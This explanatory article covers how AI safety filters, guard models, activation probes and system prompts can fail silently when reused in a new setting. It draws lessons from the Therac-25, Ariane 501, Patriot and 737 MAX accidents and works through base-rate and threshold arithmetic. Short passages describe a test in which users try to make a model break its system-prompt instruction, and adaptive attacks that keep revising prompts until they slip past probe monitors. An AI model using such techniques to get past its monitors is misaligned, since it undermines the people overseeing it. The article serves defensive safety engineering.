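# AI safeguards that fail silently when reused in a new setting

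## What a safeguard assumes about its setting

A safeguard is anything added to an AI system to prevent harm, such as standing instructions to a language model, filters on the text that goes in and comes out, training that makes the model refuse some requests, or rules about who may use it. Good safeguards take time and money to build, so developers reuse the ones they have. But every safeguard suits a particular setting, meaning its users, inputs, tasks, stakes, attackers and surrounding software. A safeguard moved to another setting will usually keep running, but it may no longer protect anyone. This is easy to overlook because a safeguard that has stopped working can look exactly like one that works. A silent failure is a loss of protection that produces no error, alarm or visible change for the operator.

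### Where safeguards sit

The main kinds of safeguard are easiest to tell apart by where they act on the route from a user's message to an answer. The first is an access rule, which determines only who may use a model or one of its capabilities. For example, OpenAI reminds customers of Trusted Access, its scheme for giving approved users access to sensitive cybersecurity capabilities, that approval does not configure their tools or working environment.

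Next the message may pass through a filter, a program that scores text for harm and flags text that scores too high. The one in Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* checks both the user's prompt and the model's reply for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. Many newer filters are guard models, language models trained or instructed to label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. In *OpenGuardrails* (2025), the guard model outputs one of those two words, and the probability of the first token (a word or piece of a word) gives a confidence score. Guard models differ in where their rules come from. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), a traditional classifier learns from thousands of examples that people have labelled under a policy, but it never receives the policy itself. OpenAI's newer guard models receive the written policy along with each item they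 classify.

The model reads a system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, before it reads the user's message. These instructions are only text, so they bind the model only as far as its training makes it rank them above what the user types. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports how well models keep to that ranking. In one test, the system message forbids the model to say "access granted" unless a secret condition holds, and the user tries to make the model say it anyway. The general-purpose model gpt-oss-120b scored 0.78 out of 1, while gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, a small guard model that OpenAI does not intend for chat, scored 0.51. The same kind of instruction can therefore be much more reliable with one model than with another.

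Refusal training, which makes a model decline harmful requests, sits in the model's own weights and travels wherever the model goes. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, judge current techniques for it not robust enough to suffice alone, and so they add a monitor. Theirs is a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations instead of its text. As the model works through a prompt of n tokens, it produces a long list of numbers x for each one. The simplest probe has a fixed list of weights w and computes

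score = (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ) / n

where w·x means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. If the score is high enough, the system can step in. The model has to compute the activations anyway, which makes the probe very cheap to run.

A conversation can continue after a request is flagged. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that when a classifier flags a biology request to the model Claude Fable 5, the request goes instead to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology.

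### What each one takes for granted

Engineers seldom write down everything that a design depends on. Massacci remarks in *Is ‘deny access’ a valid ‘fail-safe default’ principle for building security* that papers never state their tacit assumptions, and that principles based on these assumptions may no longer give a good design once the assumptions stop being true. The loss of the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996 came from such an assumption, inherited from an older rocket.

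Many of the assumptions behind AI safeguards concern the input. Microsoft trained and tested its content filter in eight languages and warns that in others "the quality might vary". *Bielik Guard* (2026), a paper on filters built for Polish, reports that multilingual guard models wrongly flagged 16–17% of harmless Polish prompts, even when judged by the models' own policies. Input length matters too. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts fail on long ones. One possible reason is that the formula above averages over tokens, so twenty harmful tokens supply half of the average in a prompt of forty tokens but only a thousandth in a document of 20,000.

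A filter also assumes a particular content policy. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that older moderation services learned a fixed list of harm categories and adapt poorly to new ones. A company with different rules can still plug in such a service, but the verdicts will follow the old rules.

A safeguard also assumes a particular underlying model. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* traces the strictness of Fable 5's filters to the hacking ability of Claude Mythos, the model on which Anthropic based it. Anthropic likewise set the safeguards on Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 in line with their gains over Opus 4.8. Safeguards strict enough for a weak model may be far too lax for a strong one. A probe depends even more closely on its model, since its weights fit that model's activations.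 *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) examines whether a probe still works after a change of model. This matters in practice because each of the four base models in that study had at least two successors within months.

Most safeguards depend on other safeguards. OpenAI can block a user whose requests look like dangerous biology or chemistry, but the block applies to an identifier, and OpenAI's *Safety checks* says product makers are responsible for stopping blocked users from opening new accounts. For its GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI placed barriers along the whole chain of steps needed to cause severe harm, so an attacker who gets past one still meets the next. Anyone who copies only one of those barriers loses the protection of the rest.

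OpenAI derived its chain from a threat model, an account of who might cause harm, how, and with what resources. Every safeguard has one, even if it is unstated. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge the limits of theirs, reporting that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, in which the attacker keeps revising a prompt until a version gets through.

### Counting a filter's mistakes

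Suppose a filter checks 10,000 prompts, of which 100 are harmful. The counts here are invented.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless prompts | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| All prompts | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

The base rate, the share of prompts in a given setting that are harmful, is 100 in 10,000, or 1%. Recall, the share of harmful prompts that the filter flags, is 90%. The false-positive rate, the share of harmless prompts that it flags, is 198 in 9,900, or 2%. Even at that rate, more than two thirds of the flags are on harmless prompts, because harmless prompts are so much more common.

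All of this depends on the threshold, the score at or above which the filter flags an item. Lowering it raises both recall and the false-positive rate. To compare filters without choosing a threshold, researchers use the AUROC, the probability that a filter scores a random harmful item above a random harmless one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. But the AUROC can be misleading about how well a filter works in use. If a new setting lowered every score by the same amount, the ranking and therefore the AUROC would not change, but a filter with the old threshold would miss more harmful prompts.

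Choosing a threshold requires a judgement about how bad each kind of mistake would be. In Microsoft's *Content filters* the default is medium severity, so text that the filter rates as low passes. Kramár and colleagues chose their threshold by minimising a weighted sum of false positives and misses, with the heaviest weight on false positives in ordinary, unrelated traffic. Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide*, by contrast, describes the model's checks as "tuned first for robustness", which means they sometimes stop harmless technical work. The company justifies this on the grounds that misuse in biology could be catastrophic. Both choices are reasonable in their original settings, but a developer who reuses a threshold also adopts the judgement behind it, usually without noticing.

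Recall and the other metrics also depend on the data used to measure them. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a classifier was built on and the data it is used on. It can hurt performance even when nothing else changes. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), a standard probe built on one collection of mathematics problems, MATH, reached an AUROC of only 63.0 (out of 100) on another, GSM8K, with the same underlying model. If x is a text and y is its label, harmful or harmless, the data follow a joint distribution P(x, y). A shift may change P(y), the base rate; P(x), the mix of texts; or P(y | x), the label a given text should get under the policy in force.

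### Why nobody notices

Unlike a crash, a filter failure can go unnoticed, because a filter that passes harmful text leaves the same trace as one with nothing to catch. In both cases, requests are answered and nothing is flagged. Klymok (2025), a developer writing on Microsoft's support forum, had configured content filters for an agent (a language model that can act through tools) and found that they never triggered and the agent replied as usual. He noticed because he had deliberately tried to set off every category, which ordinary users have no reason to do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a related warning that, in tests of the model's behaviour, an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

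Partial failures are even harder to notice. Suppose a new setting cuts the recall of the filter in the table from 90% to 30%. The filter now catches 30 harmful prompts instead of 90 but still raises 198 false alarms, so total flags fall only from 288 to 228. An operator who watches that total would see a drop of about a fifth and might well attribute it to lower traffic that day.

An electric lock can be designed to fail open, so that the bolt opens when the power goes out, or to fail closed, so that it stays shut. Security engineers use the same terms. MITRE's public catalogue of software weaknesses includes "failing open", in which a product falls back to a less secure state after an error and its administrators have "a false sense of security". For AI safeguards, the terms also cover mistakes, not only breakdowns. A safeguard fails open when it lets harm through and fails closed when it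 blocks harmless use.

Microsoft designed its filter to fail open. If the filter is offline or too slow, the request completes without filtering and returns code 200, the web's usual signal for success. An error entry in the response records that no filtering took place, and Microsoft advises developers to check for it. If a developer's program ignores the entry, the failure is silent. OpenAI advises that software able to take sensitive cybersecurity actions should instead fail closed when review is unavailable.

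When a safeguard fails by blocking harmless requests, users complain. When Understanding AI's writer asked Fable 5 "What is protein?", the filter switched him to a weaker model. He noticed at once, and the same question soon got a normal answer. JDA (2026), in *Azure AI Foundry Agent*, reported to Microsoft that a violence filter was blocking a forensic engineering firm's own factual records of forklift accidents. In both cases, the person blocked had evidence of the fault and wanted it fixed. When a filter lets harmful text through, the person who gets it may be an attacker, who will not report the failure. Massacci reprints a principle from 1975 that a mechanism that explicitly grants permission tends to fail by refusing, which people quickly detect, whereas one that explicitly excludes tends to fail by allowing, which "may go unnoticed in normal use". The second case applies to most AI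 filters, because they work by exclusion.

Failing closed is not always the safe choice. Massacci argues that refusal protects information well but machinery badly. He cites the Ethiopian Airlines pilots who, in March 2019, could not override control software that was acting on faulty sensor readings.

### The portability trap

*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) gave the general problem an early name, the portability trap. The trap is failing to understand that an algorithm designed for one social context may mislead or do harm in another. It is one of five errors the paper describes in work on software meant to make or support decisions fairly, such as the risk scores that American judges see before deciding whom to release until trial. Selbst and colleagues attribute it partly to programming culture, which teaches people to prize code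 that works anywhere, and partly to machine learning, which groups problems by the form of the task. Predicting reoffending, loan default and bad employees all count as classification, so one tool appears to fit all of them. Sorting prompts into harmful and harmless is classification too. Selbst and colleagues think that even two court districts may differ too much for the same system to work in both.

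Distribution shift is only part of the problem when a safeguard is reused in a new setting. Methods for adapting a classifier to new data treat a change of context as a change in P(x, y), the joint distribution of inputs and labels. That distribution doesn't capture how much harm an error does or which other protections surround a filter. A false positive in hiring may mean a little extra work for an employer, but in criminal justice it can keep a person locked up.

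Selbst and colleagues argue from concepts and cases, not experiments, and some safeguards can keep working in a new setting. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* reports that its improved probe, moved to a different model and from MATH to GSM8K at the same time, still scored 7.4 points above a standard probe that had stayed with its own model. Probes for unsafe content transferred less uniformly, so whether a given safeguard works in a new setting has to be measured case by case.

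Six kinds of change cause most of these failures. The base rate may change, or mistakes may become more or less harmful. Inputs may arrive in an unfamiliar language or form, or under a policy that allows and forbids different things. Developers may expand the surrounding system by adding retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which puts documents found by a search into the prompt before the model answers, or by turning a chatbot into an agent that sends mail and runs code. An update may replace the underlying model while the safeguard stays the same. The users may be children or patients when the designers assumed healthy adults. Attackers may be more skilled or patient than the threat model assumed, or may appear when it assumed there would be none.

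## Accidents caused by reused safety software

Engineers ran into several of these changes decades before language model filters existed. A radiation machine, a rocket and a missile battery all failed because software that had worked well in one setting was used in another, and nobody had properly checked a difference between the two. Investigators could read the code and question the people involved, so they could trace each failure to a particular assumption.

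### Therac-25: the missing interlocks

The Therac-25 treated cancer patients with beams of electrons or X-rays. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) supplied eleven machines to clinics in the United States and Canada. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machines gave six patients massive overdoses. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the history from lawsuits and government files.

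In electron mode, magnets spread a weak beam over the treatment area. In X-ray mode, the beam strikes a target to produce X-rays, and a cone-shaped filter then absorbs much of their energy, so the current has to be about 100 times stronger. A turntable moves the right equipment into place for each mode. If the strong beam comes on while the turntable is in the wrong position, the patient can receive an enormous dose.

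An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks, devices that stop a machine from running unless its parts are correctly in place. AECL and its French partner CGR had made the Therac-20 by adding a computer to an older machine that could work without one, and they kept the older machine's protections. AECL designed the Therac-25 around the computer and decided not to duplicate all of the Therac-20's protective hardware. But its engineers adapted the program of a still older model, the Therac-6, and reused Therac-20 routines to handle electron mode. The company's quality assurance manager apparently did not know about the Therac-20 routines.

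The program mishandled quick corrections to the treatment mode. Most treatments used X-rays, so operators sometimes typed "x" out of habit when they wanted "e" for electrons, then moved the cursor up and changed it. Leveson and Turner explain that one routine read the typed mode to set the beam, while another read it to position the turntable. If the operator made the correction quickly, the first routine had already read the mode and kept the X-ray settings, but the second moved the turntable to the electron position. The program apparently never compared the beam settings with the turntable position.

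An operator in Tyler, Texas, made such a correction on 21 March 1986. The machine stopped, displayed "Malfunction 54" and indicated that it had delivered 6 of the 202 units of radiation she had requested. Pauses like this were routine, so she pressed the key to proceed, and the machine fired again. The patient's doctors had prescribed 180 rads, but later simulations put his dose at 16,500 to 25,000. He died five months later. Three weeks after his accident, she made the same correction for another patient, who also died.

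The display showed a low reading because the concentrated beam saturated the chambers that measured the radiation, which made a huge overdose look like an underdose. Operators had also learned to ignore malfunction messages. At another clinic, a therapist reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. AECL's 1983 safety analysis had left out programming errors, yet it put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, the company suspected a faulty switch, modified it and announced that safety had improved by at least five orders of magnitude. Staff at a hospital in Yakima, Washington, knew of that figure when a patient developed striped reddening on her hip, and they did not believe the machine could have caused it.

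The best evidence that the old interlocks had been masking the error came from Chicago. Frank Borger, a physicist at a university radiation centre, had a Therac-20 on which students learned to give treatments. Whenever a new class started, the machine's fuses and breakers tripped as often as three times a week, and then the trouble disappeared for months. After the Tyler accidents, Borger found by experiment that the students' unusual ways of editing a prescription were setting off the same error. The Therac-20's protective circuits kept the beam off, so the only consequence was a blown fuse. The software was safe as long as the machine had those circuits, but nobody had written this condition down because nobody had known that the error existed.

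The shared error explains the two accidents in Tyler but not the whole series. A later overdose in Yakima came from a different software defect, and Leveson and Turner think software probably caused the Hamilton overdose too, though no one proved it. The missing interlocks mattered more than any single error, since without them many kinds of software error could harm a patient. The US Food and Drug Administration also concluded that software alone could not assure safe operation, and AECL eventually added hardware protection, including a circuit that stops the beam after one excessive pulse.

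Leveson and Turner conclude that safety "is a quality of the system in which the software is used". On this view, it makes little sense to call a routine safe without knowing the system around it. Engineers have been slow to accept this. In *The Therac-25*, a retrospective written 30 years after the accidents, Leveson finds that software still often replaces standard hardware backups and interlocks in medical devices, aircraft and nuclear power plants.

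### Ariane 501: the missing trajectory

The first Ariane 5 rocket took off on 4 June 1996 and broke up less than a minute later. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Ariane 501 Inquiry Board, 1996), the official report, attributes the failure to software in the inertial reference system, which uses gyroscopes and accelerometers to work out which way a rocket is pointing and how it is moving. The system was practically the same as the one that had worked well on Ariane 4.

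Before launch, the rocket's inertial reference system has to align itself by finding the vertical and true north, which takes 45 minutes or more. On Ariane 4, the system entered flight mode nine seconds before lift-off, and the alignment software kept running for 50 seconds after that. If the countdown stopped in those last nine seconds, the launch crew could resume it without waiting for a full realignment. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need the feature, but the project kept it "for commonality reasons". As a result, the alignment software ran for about 40 seconds after lift-off, although it was designed for a stationary rocket.

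Part of that software converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity from a 64-bit format to a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767, so a larger value would cause an error. Protecting every such conversion would have taken computing time, and the designers had set a maximum workload of 80% for the computer. They found seven variables at risk and protected four. They left the other three, including this one, unprotected because they judged them to be either physically limited or well within a safe margin. This was true of the horizontal variable on Ariane 4, whose trajectory kept the value well within range during the 40 seconds, but horizontal velocity built up five times as fast on Ariane 5.

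The rocket carried two inertial reference systems, one active and one on standby. The standby unit failed 36.7 seconds after the command to ignite the main engine, and the active unit failed for the same reason about 0.05 seconds later. Their specification required the processor to shut down after any error of this kind. Shutting down makes sense after a random hardware fault, because the other unit can take over, but here both units ran the same software on much the same data. The active unit then sent diagnostic information to the main computer, which treated it as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and aerodynamic forces tore the rocket apart.

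The loss of the safety margin was silent until Ariane 5 launched and broke up. Neither Ariane 4 flights nor Ariane 5 tests revealed it. The project partners had agreed to leave the new rocket's trajectory out of the system's requirements, so the supplier never tested the unit against that flight path, although it did test the unit under harsher environmental conditions than Ariane 5 would impose.

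The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board describes a ground test that would have exposed the fault. Engineers would have mounted the inertial unit on a turntable to imitate the rocket's rotation and fed it artificial accelerometer signals that matched the predicted flight. Simulations of complete flights could also have exposed the fault. The project originally planned to use the real inertial units in these simulations, but in 1992 it decided to simulate the units as well. The Board accepts that the reasons for this decision were technically valid, but objects to the underlying assumption that qualification tests or earlier use on Ariane 4 had already validated the units for Ariane 5. When investigators later ran the software with the actual trajectory, it failed just as it had in flight.

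Reviewers were also unlikely to catch the problem by reading the code or the specification. The code contained no direct explanation of why three variables had no protection, and the specification did not list the operating restrictions that resulted from leaving them unprotected. The Board argues that every mission-critical device should carry a "declaration of limitation" stating such restrictions. Anyone comparing that declaration with the Ariane 5 trajectory could have seen the conflict. *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations*, published by the European Space Agency, also calls for comparing the software's assumptions with the restrictions on the equipment's use and verifying the range of values that each variable can take.

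### Patriot at Dhahran: 100 hours on one clock

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. A Patriot missile battery guarding the nearby air base never fired at the Scud. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, attributes the failure to a small error in measuring time.

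The army had designed the Patriot for Europe, against aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about 1,500 miles per hour. A battery would move often to avoid detection and operate for only a few hours in one place. In the Gulf, batteries stood in fixed positions and faced Scuds flying at about 3,750 miles per hour. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours.

After the radar detects a possible Scud, the computer predicts where the missile should appear next. It then looks only in a limited area around that point, called the range gate. Finding the object there confirms that it is a Scud. The prediction depends on velocity and time, and the computer counted time in tenths of a second. To turn the count into seconds it needed the number 0.1, which has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form. The computer worked with only 24 bits, so it lost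 a little precision with each tenth of a second. In 100 hours there are 3,600,000 tenths of a second, and by then the total error was 0.3433 seconds. The error per tenth was therefore

0.3433 s / 3,600,000 ≈ 0.000000095 s

GAO gives these figures for how the error grew:

| Hours of continuous operation | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
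| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The distances imply a target moving at about 2,000 metres per second, somewhat faster than the speed GAO gives for a Scud, which is 3,750 miles per hour (1,676 metres per second). At GAO's speed, the shift after 100 hours would be about 575 metres, which is still far too much. The error hardly mattered in the Patriot's original setting, where the same calculation gives a shift of about 9 metres after four hours for an aircraft flying at 1,500 miles per hour.

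On 11 February, two weeks before the attack, the army received Israeli data that showed a 20% shift in the range gate after eight hours of running. The system loses a Scud when the shift reaches 50%, and since the shift grows in proportion to time, that would happen after about 20 hours. Army officials did not do this calculation. They assumed that other users did not run their batteries for so long, and although they corrected the software, they did not tell users when the old version would stop working. On 21 February they warned users only about "very long run times". Switching the system off and on again would have reset the clock in 60 to 90 seconds. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, one day after the attack.

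Better records might have revealed the drift sooner. The Patriot had no built-in recorder, and American commanders declined to attach external ones because they feared these might shut the system down. The Israelis used them, which is how the army learned of the problem. Without a recorder, the crew had little means of noticing the drift, since the battery was on and scanning and a Scud outside the range gate went unconfirmed.

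### MCAS: a function without its safeguards

Boeing's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) is a less clear case of reuse. This flight software pushes an aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicates that the angle between the wing and the oncoming air (the angle of attack) is too high. It contributed to two 737 MAX crashes, Lion Air in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines in March 2019, which killed 346 people in total. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) confirms that Boeing had earlier installed MCAS on a military refuelling tanker, the KC-46A. The tanker's version used at least two sensors, moved the tail surface only once per activation and let pilots cancel it by pulling back on the stick. The 737 MAX version relied on one sensor at a time and could act repeatedly. In 2016 Boeing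 also extended it to lower speeds and raised the tail surface's maximum movement from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly.

The committee calls the two designs fundamentally different and does not establish that Boeing copied the code. Bellamy (2019) reports a more specific link in *Aviation Today*: regulators found that MCAS used a lookup table that held high-speed values in the tanker configuration, and that low-speed values were added during flight testing of the 737 MAX. The safest conclusion is that a function was moved to a new aircraft without the protections that had limited it on the old one.

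A panel of international regulators found a gap in the certification rules that helps explain how this passed review. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), reviewers certifying a new version of an aircraft concentrate on what has changed and what the changes affect. The angle-of-attack sensors fell outside that focus because they were the same as on the previous 737 and MCAS did not affect them, even though they affected MCAS. The panel recommended that reviewers also examine the areas that affect a change. The same gap can open when a developer adds an old filter to a new product and reviews only the filter.

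### The case for reuse

Engineers still have good reason to reuse safety software. Code that has run for years has been exposed to conditions that no test designer would have thought of. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board presumes that the project kept the alignment function because changing software that worked well seemed unwise. That concern was reasonable, because a change can fail to fix a fault or can make the software more dangerous. AECL found problems with the cursor key in 1985 and twice believed that it had fixed them. Boeing's late redesign of MCAS gave the software more power to push the nose down, and so to do harm. Even a good correction can take a system out of service. The army modified the Patriot's software six times during the conflict, and each installation took a battery out of action for at least an hour or two.

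Leveson and Turner call it naive to assume that heavy past use makes software safe to transfer to a new setting, and suggest that a complete rewrite may be safer in many cases. They don't compare rewritten and reused programs to support this suggestion. Accident reports can't provide that comparison either, because they don't cover cases where reused software works, so they show how reuse can fail but give almost no evidence of how often it does.

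These accidents show that a good safety record is evidence only for the conditions in which the software has run. Safety engineers call an appeal to such a record a proven-in-use argument. AECL's quality assurance manager once told hospital users that the company had tested the Therac-25 software for 2,700 hours, then clarified that he meant hours of use. In Tyler, more than 500 patients had received treatment over two years before the first serious accident, which shows how rarely an operator made that particular correction at that speed. The Therac-20's clean record reflected the combination of its software and its interlocks. Ariane 4's record covered only its own trajectory, so no number of successful flights could have shown how the software would behave at velocities the rocket never reached.

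Engineers who reuse software can usually keep some of it and change the rest. The Board's first recommendation after the Ariane accident was to switch off the alignment function immediately after lift-off. That would have removed the cause of the failure and left the rest of a well-tried system in place.

### Three types of failure

The accidents fall into three types, which need different tests because an engineer can easily check for one and overlook another.

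| Type | Accidents | Test that could expose it | Possible counterpart among AI safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing companion protection | Therac-25, 737 MAX | Make the reused part fail and see what stops the harm | A company copies a filter but not the account blocks and human review that backed it up |
| Changed operating range | Ariane 501 | Feed in realistic data from the new setting | A filter developed on short prompts has to check long documents |
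| Longer operation | Patriot | Run the system for as long as users will run it | An agent receives its safety instructions once, at the start of a task that lasts for days |

The types can overlap. Scuds flew faster than the targets the army had designed the Patriot for, so the Patriot's operating range changed as well. The higher speed also multiplied the effect of the clock error. MCAS lost companion protections and also began to act at lower speeds.

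The first type is the hardest to find by testing the reused part alone. A developer could run the Therac-20's routines on a simulator, find that they behaved as they always had, and conclude that nothing was wrong. In the other two types, the part itself misbehaves if it is given the right input or run for long enough.

### Where the comparison with learned filters breaks down

A good record in one setting does not show that a learned filter will work in another, and the same was true of the accident software. The Ariane rocket also carried two identical units, which protected it against a random fault in one of them but not against an error in their shared design. Two guard models trained on similar examples may likewise miss the same harmful prompts, in which case the second adds much less protection than its developer expects.

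The Ariane and Patriot software had exact limits. Engineers could list the seven risky conversions on Ariane, and anyone who knew the Patriot's clock error could calculate when tracking would fail. But a learned filter has no line of code that sets the longest prompt or the dialects it can handle. Its developer can declare some limits, such as the languages in its test data, but people will discover others only by measuring them.

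A filter's failures in a new setting are also harder to measure than Ariane's. The rocket's horizontal variable caused no failures in the old setting and failed in every simulation of the new flight, so a single realistic test would have revealed the problem. A filter makes some mistakes even where it works well, and a new setting may only make them more common. Suppose a developer tests a filter that normally has 90% recall on 20 harmful prompts from a new setting. Even if its recall is unchanged, the filter will miss four or more of them about 13% of the time. Four misses would therefore be weak evidence that recall had fallen, even though four is the expected number at 80% recall.

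The people involved may also differ in intent. The operator in Tyler and the students in Chicago triggered the error by accident, whereas an attacker looks for a filter's errors on purpose.

The accidents also produced evidence that people eventually had to face. Leveson and Turner observe that patients' reactions were the only real indication of how serious the Therac-25's problems were, and even then no one found the software error until the second accident in Tyler. When a chatbot's filter fails, there may be no evidence linking it to the harm, because a person who gets dangerous instructions may use them months later and somewhere else.

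## The same filter with different base rates and costs

A filter can become unfit for its job in a new setting even if its error rates don't change. Suppose a company's filter has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1% wherever the company uses it. (Unfamiliar inputs often lower recall too, but that is a separate problem.) The settings differ only in what share of the messages are harmful and how serious each mistake is.

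### What the base rate does

The table shows this filter's results on 100,000 messages at three base rates. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are harmful.

| Base rate | Harmful messages | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 10 | 9 | 1 | about 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 990 | 48% |
| 10% | 10,000 | 9,000 | 1,000 | 900 | 91% |

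Suppose the company built the filter for a public chatbot with a base rate of 1%, where nearly half of the flags are right. If it adds the filter to a tool for its own staff, where one message in 10,000 is harmful, reviewers will have to read about 112 flagged messages to find each harmful one, and they will certainly notice. If it adds the filter to a forum where one message in ten is harmful, 91% of the flags will be right, and reviewers may conclude that the filter is working better than ever. But ten times as many harmful messages will get through as on the chatbot, and reviewers won't see them.

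The pattern is easier to follow in odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A flag multiplies the odds of harm by a fixed number:

odds after a flag = odds before × recall / false-positive rate

For this filter, the multiplier is 0.90 / 0.01 = 90. At a base rate of 1%, the odds rise from 1 to 99 to 90 to 99, a probability of 48%. At a base rate of 0.01%, they start at 1 to 9,999 and rise to less than 1 to 100. For half of the flags to be right at that base rate, the false-positive rate must fall from 1% to about 0.009%. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson made this argument about systems that detect computer network break-ins. He concluded that the false-alarm rate limits how well these systems can perform, and that the rate they need may sometimes be unattainable.

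The same arithmetic applied in 2025, when Amazon scanned billions of items from the public web for child sexual abuse material before training AI models on them. Amazon flagged 1,098,047 items and reported them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which collects such reports in the United States. Human reviewers later confirmed only 4,376, so 99.60% of the flags were false alarms. Yet if "billions" means at least two billion, the scan's false-positive rate was at most about 0.055%, far below the 1% in the example above.

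The number of misses also depends on the base rate, which makes safety scores hard to compare. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) notes that a 1% failure rate means much more harm in a common category than in a rare one. It multiplies the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how often such requests occur in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. These estimates are rough, but they can change which risks look largest.

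### What each mistake costs

Whether 990 false alarms are too many depends on what they cost and what the filter prevents. Let C_FP be the cost of a false alarm, C_FN the cost of a miss, and p the probability that a particular message is harmful. Flagging the message costs C_FP if it turns out to be harmless, so the expected cost of flagging is (1 − p) × C_FP. Letting it pass costs C_FN if it turns out to be harmful, so the expected cost of passing is p × C_FN. Flagging is cheaper when

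(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The right-hand side is the best threshold. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) is a standard reference for such decisions. Only the ratio of the two costs matters, because multiplying both costs by the same positive number leaves the best decision unchanged (LMU Munich lecture slides).

A forum owner might think that showing an insult is 9 times as bad as hiding a harmless post. The filter should then flag a post when its probability of being an insult is above 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.1. For a chatbot that might help someone make a biological weapon, a miss could easily be 999 times as bad as a false alarm, which gives a threshold of 0.001, or far worse, which gives an even lower one. A message with a 0.01 probability of harm should therefore pass on the forum and get flagged on the chatbot.

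Costs can even decide whether a filter is worth having. At a base rate of 0.01%, the example filter raises 1,000 false alarms and misses one harmful message. If a false alarm costs one unit and a miss costs nine, the total is 1,009 units. Without the filter, ten misses would cost only 90 units, so the company should switch it off. But if a miss costs 999 units, the total is 1,999 units with the filter and 9,990 without it.

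Amazon used the flags from one scan of its AI training data for two purposes, for which false alarms have different consequences. Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data* quotes the company as saying that it deliberately used "an over-inclusive threshold". This makes sense for choosing training data, because losing a harmless picture out of billions hardly matters, while training on a picture of abuse could do serious harm. But Amazon also sent the flagged items to NCMEC, where a false alarm can waste investigators' time. A second check before reporting would have allowed a different threshold for each purpose. Amazon (2026) told the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee that it had retracted the false reports and added more filtering.

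Some ways of choosing a threshold weigh misses against false alarms without stating the weights. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) picks the threshold that maximises the Youden index, which is recall minus the false-positive rate, on 100 harmful and 100 harmless texts. One percentage point of recall therefore counts for as much as one point of the false-positive rate. On an evenly split test set, this makes a miss exactly as bad as a false alarm. At a base rate of 1%, however, one point of recall is 10 messages in 100,000 and one point of the false-positive rate is 990, so anyone who keeps the same threshold is in effect treating a miss as 99 times as bad as a false alarm.

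The F1 score, another popular target, combines precision and recall in one number and has a similar weakness. In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026), a filter called Jev reached its best F1 score, 0.971, at a threshold of 0.60. The paper warns that this threshold may not be the best one for limiting harmful answers while keeping refusals of harmless requests acceptable.

### Correcting scores for a new base rate

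The cost rule needs a probability, and a filter's score may stop being one when the base rate changes. Suppose that in the old setting exactly half of the messages scoring 0.5 are harmful. That score reflects both the evidence in the text and how common harmful messages were:

odds of harm = base-rate odds × strength of the evidence

The strength of the evidence is how many times likelier the text is among harmful messages than among harmless ones. If this stays the same, only the first factor needs replacing:

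new odds = old odds × (new base-rate odds / old base-rate odds)

A score of 0.5 means the odds that a text is harmful are 1 to 1. Moving from a base rate of 1% to 10% raises the base-rate odds from 1/99 to 1/9, a factor of 11. The new odds for a text with the same score are therefore 11 to 1, a probability of 11/12 or about 0.92. At a base rate of 0.01%, the same calculation gives a probability of about 0.01.

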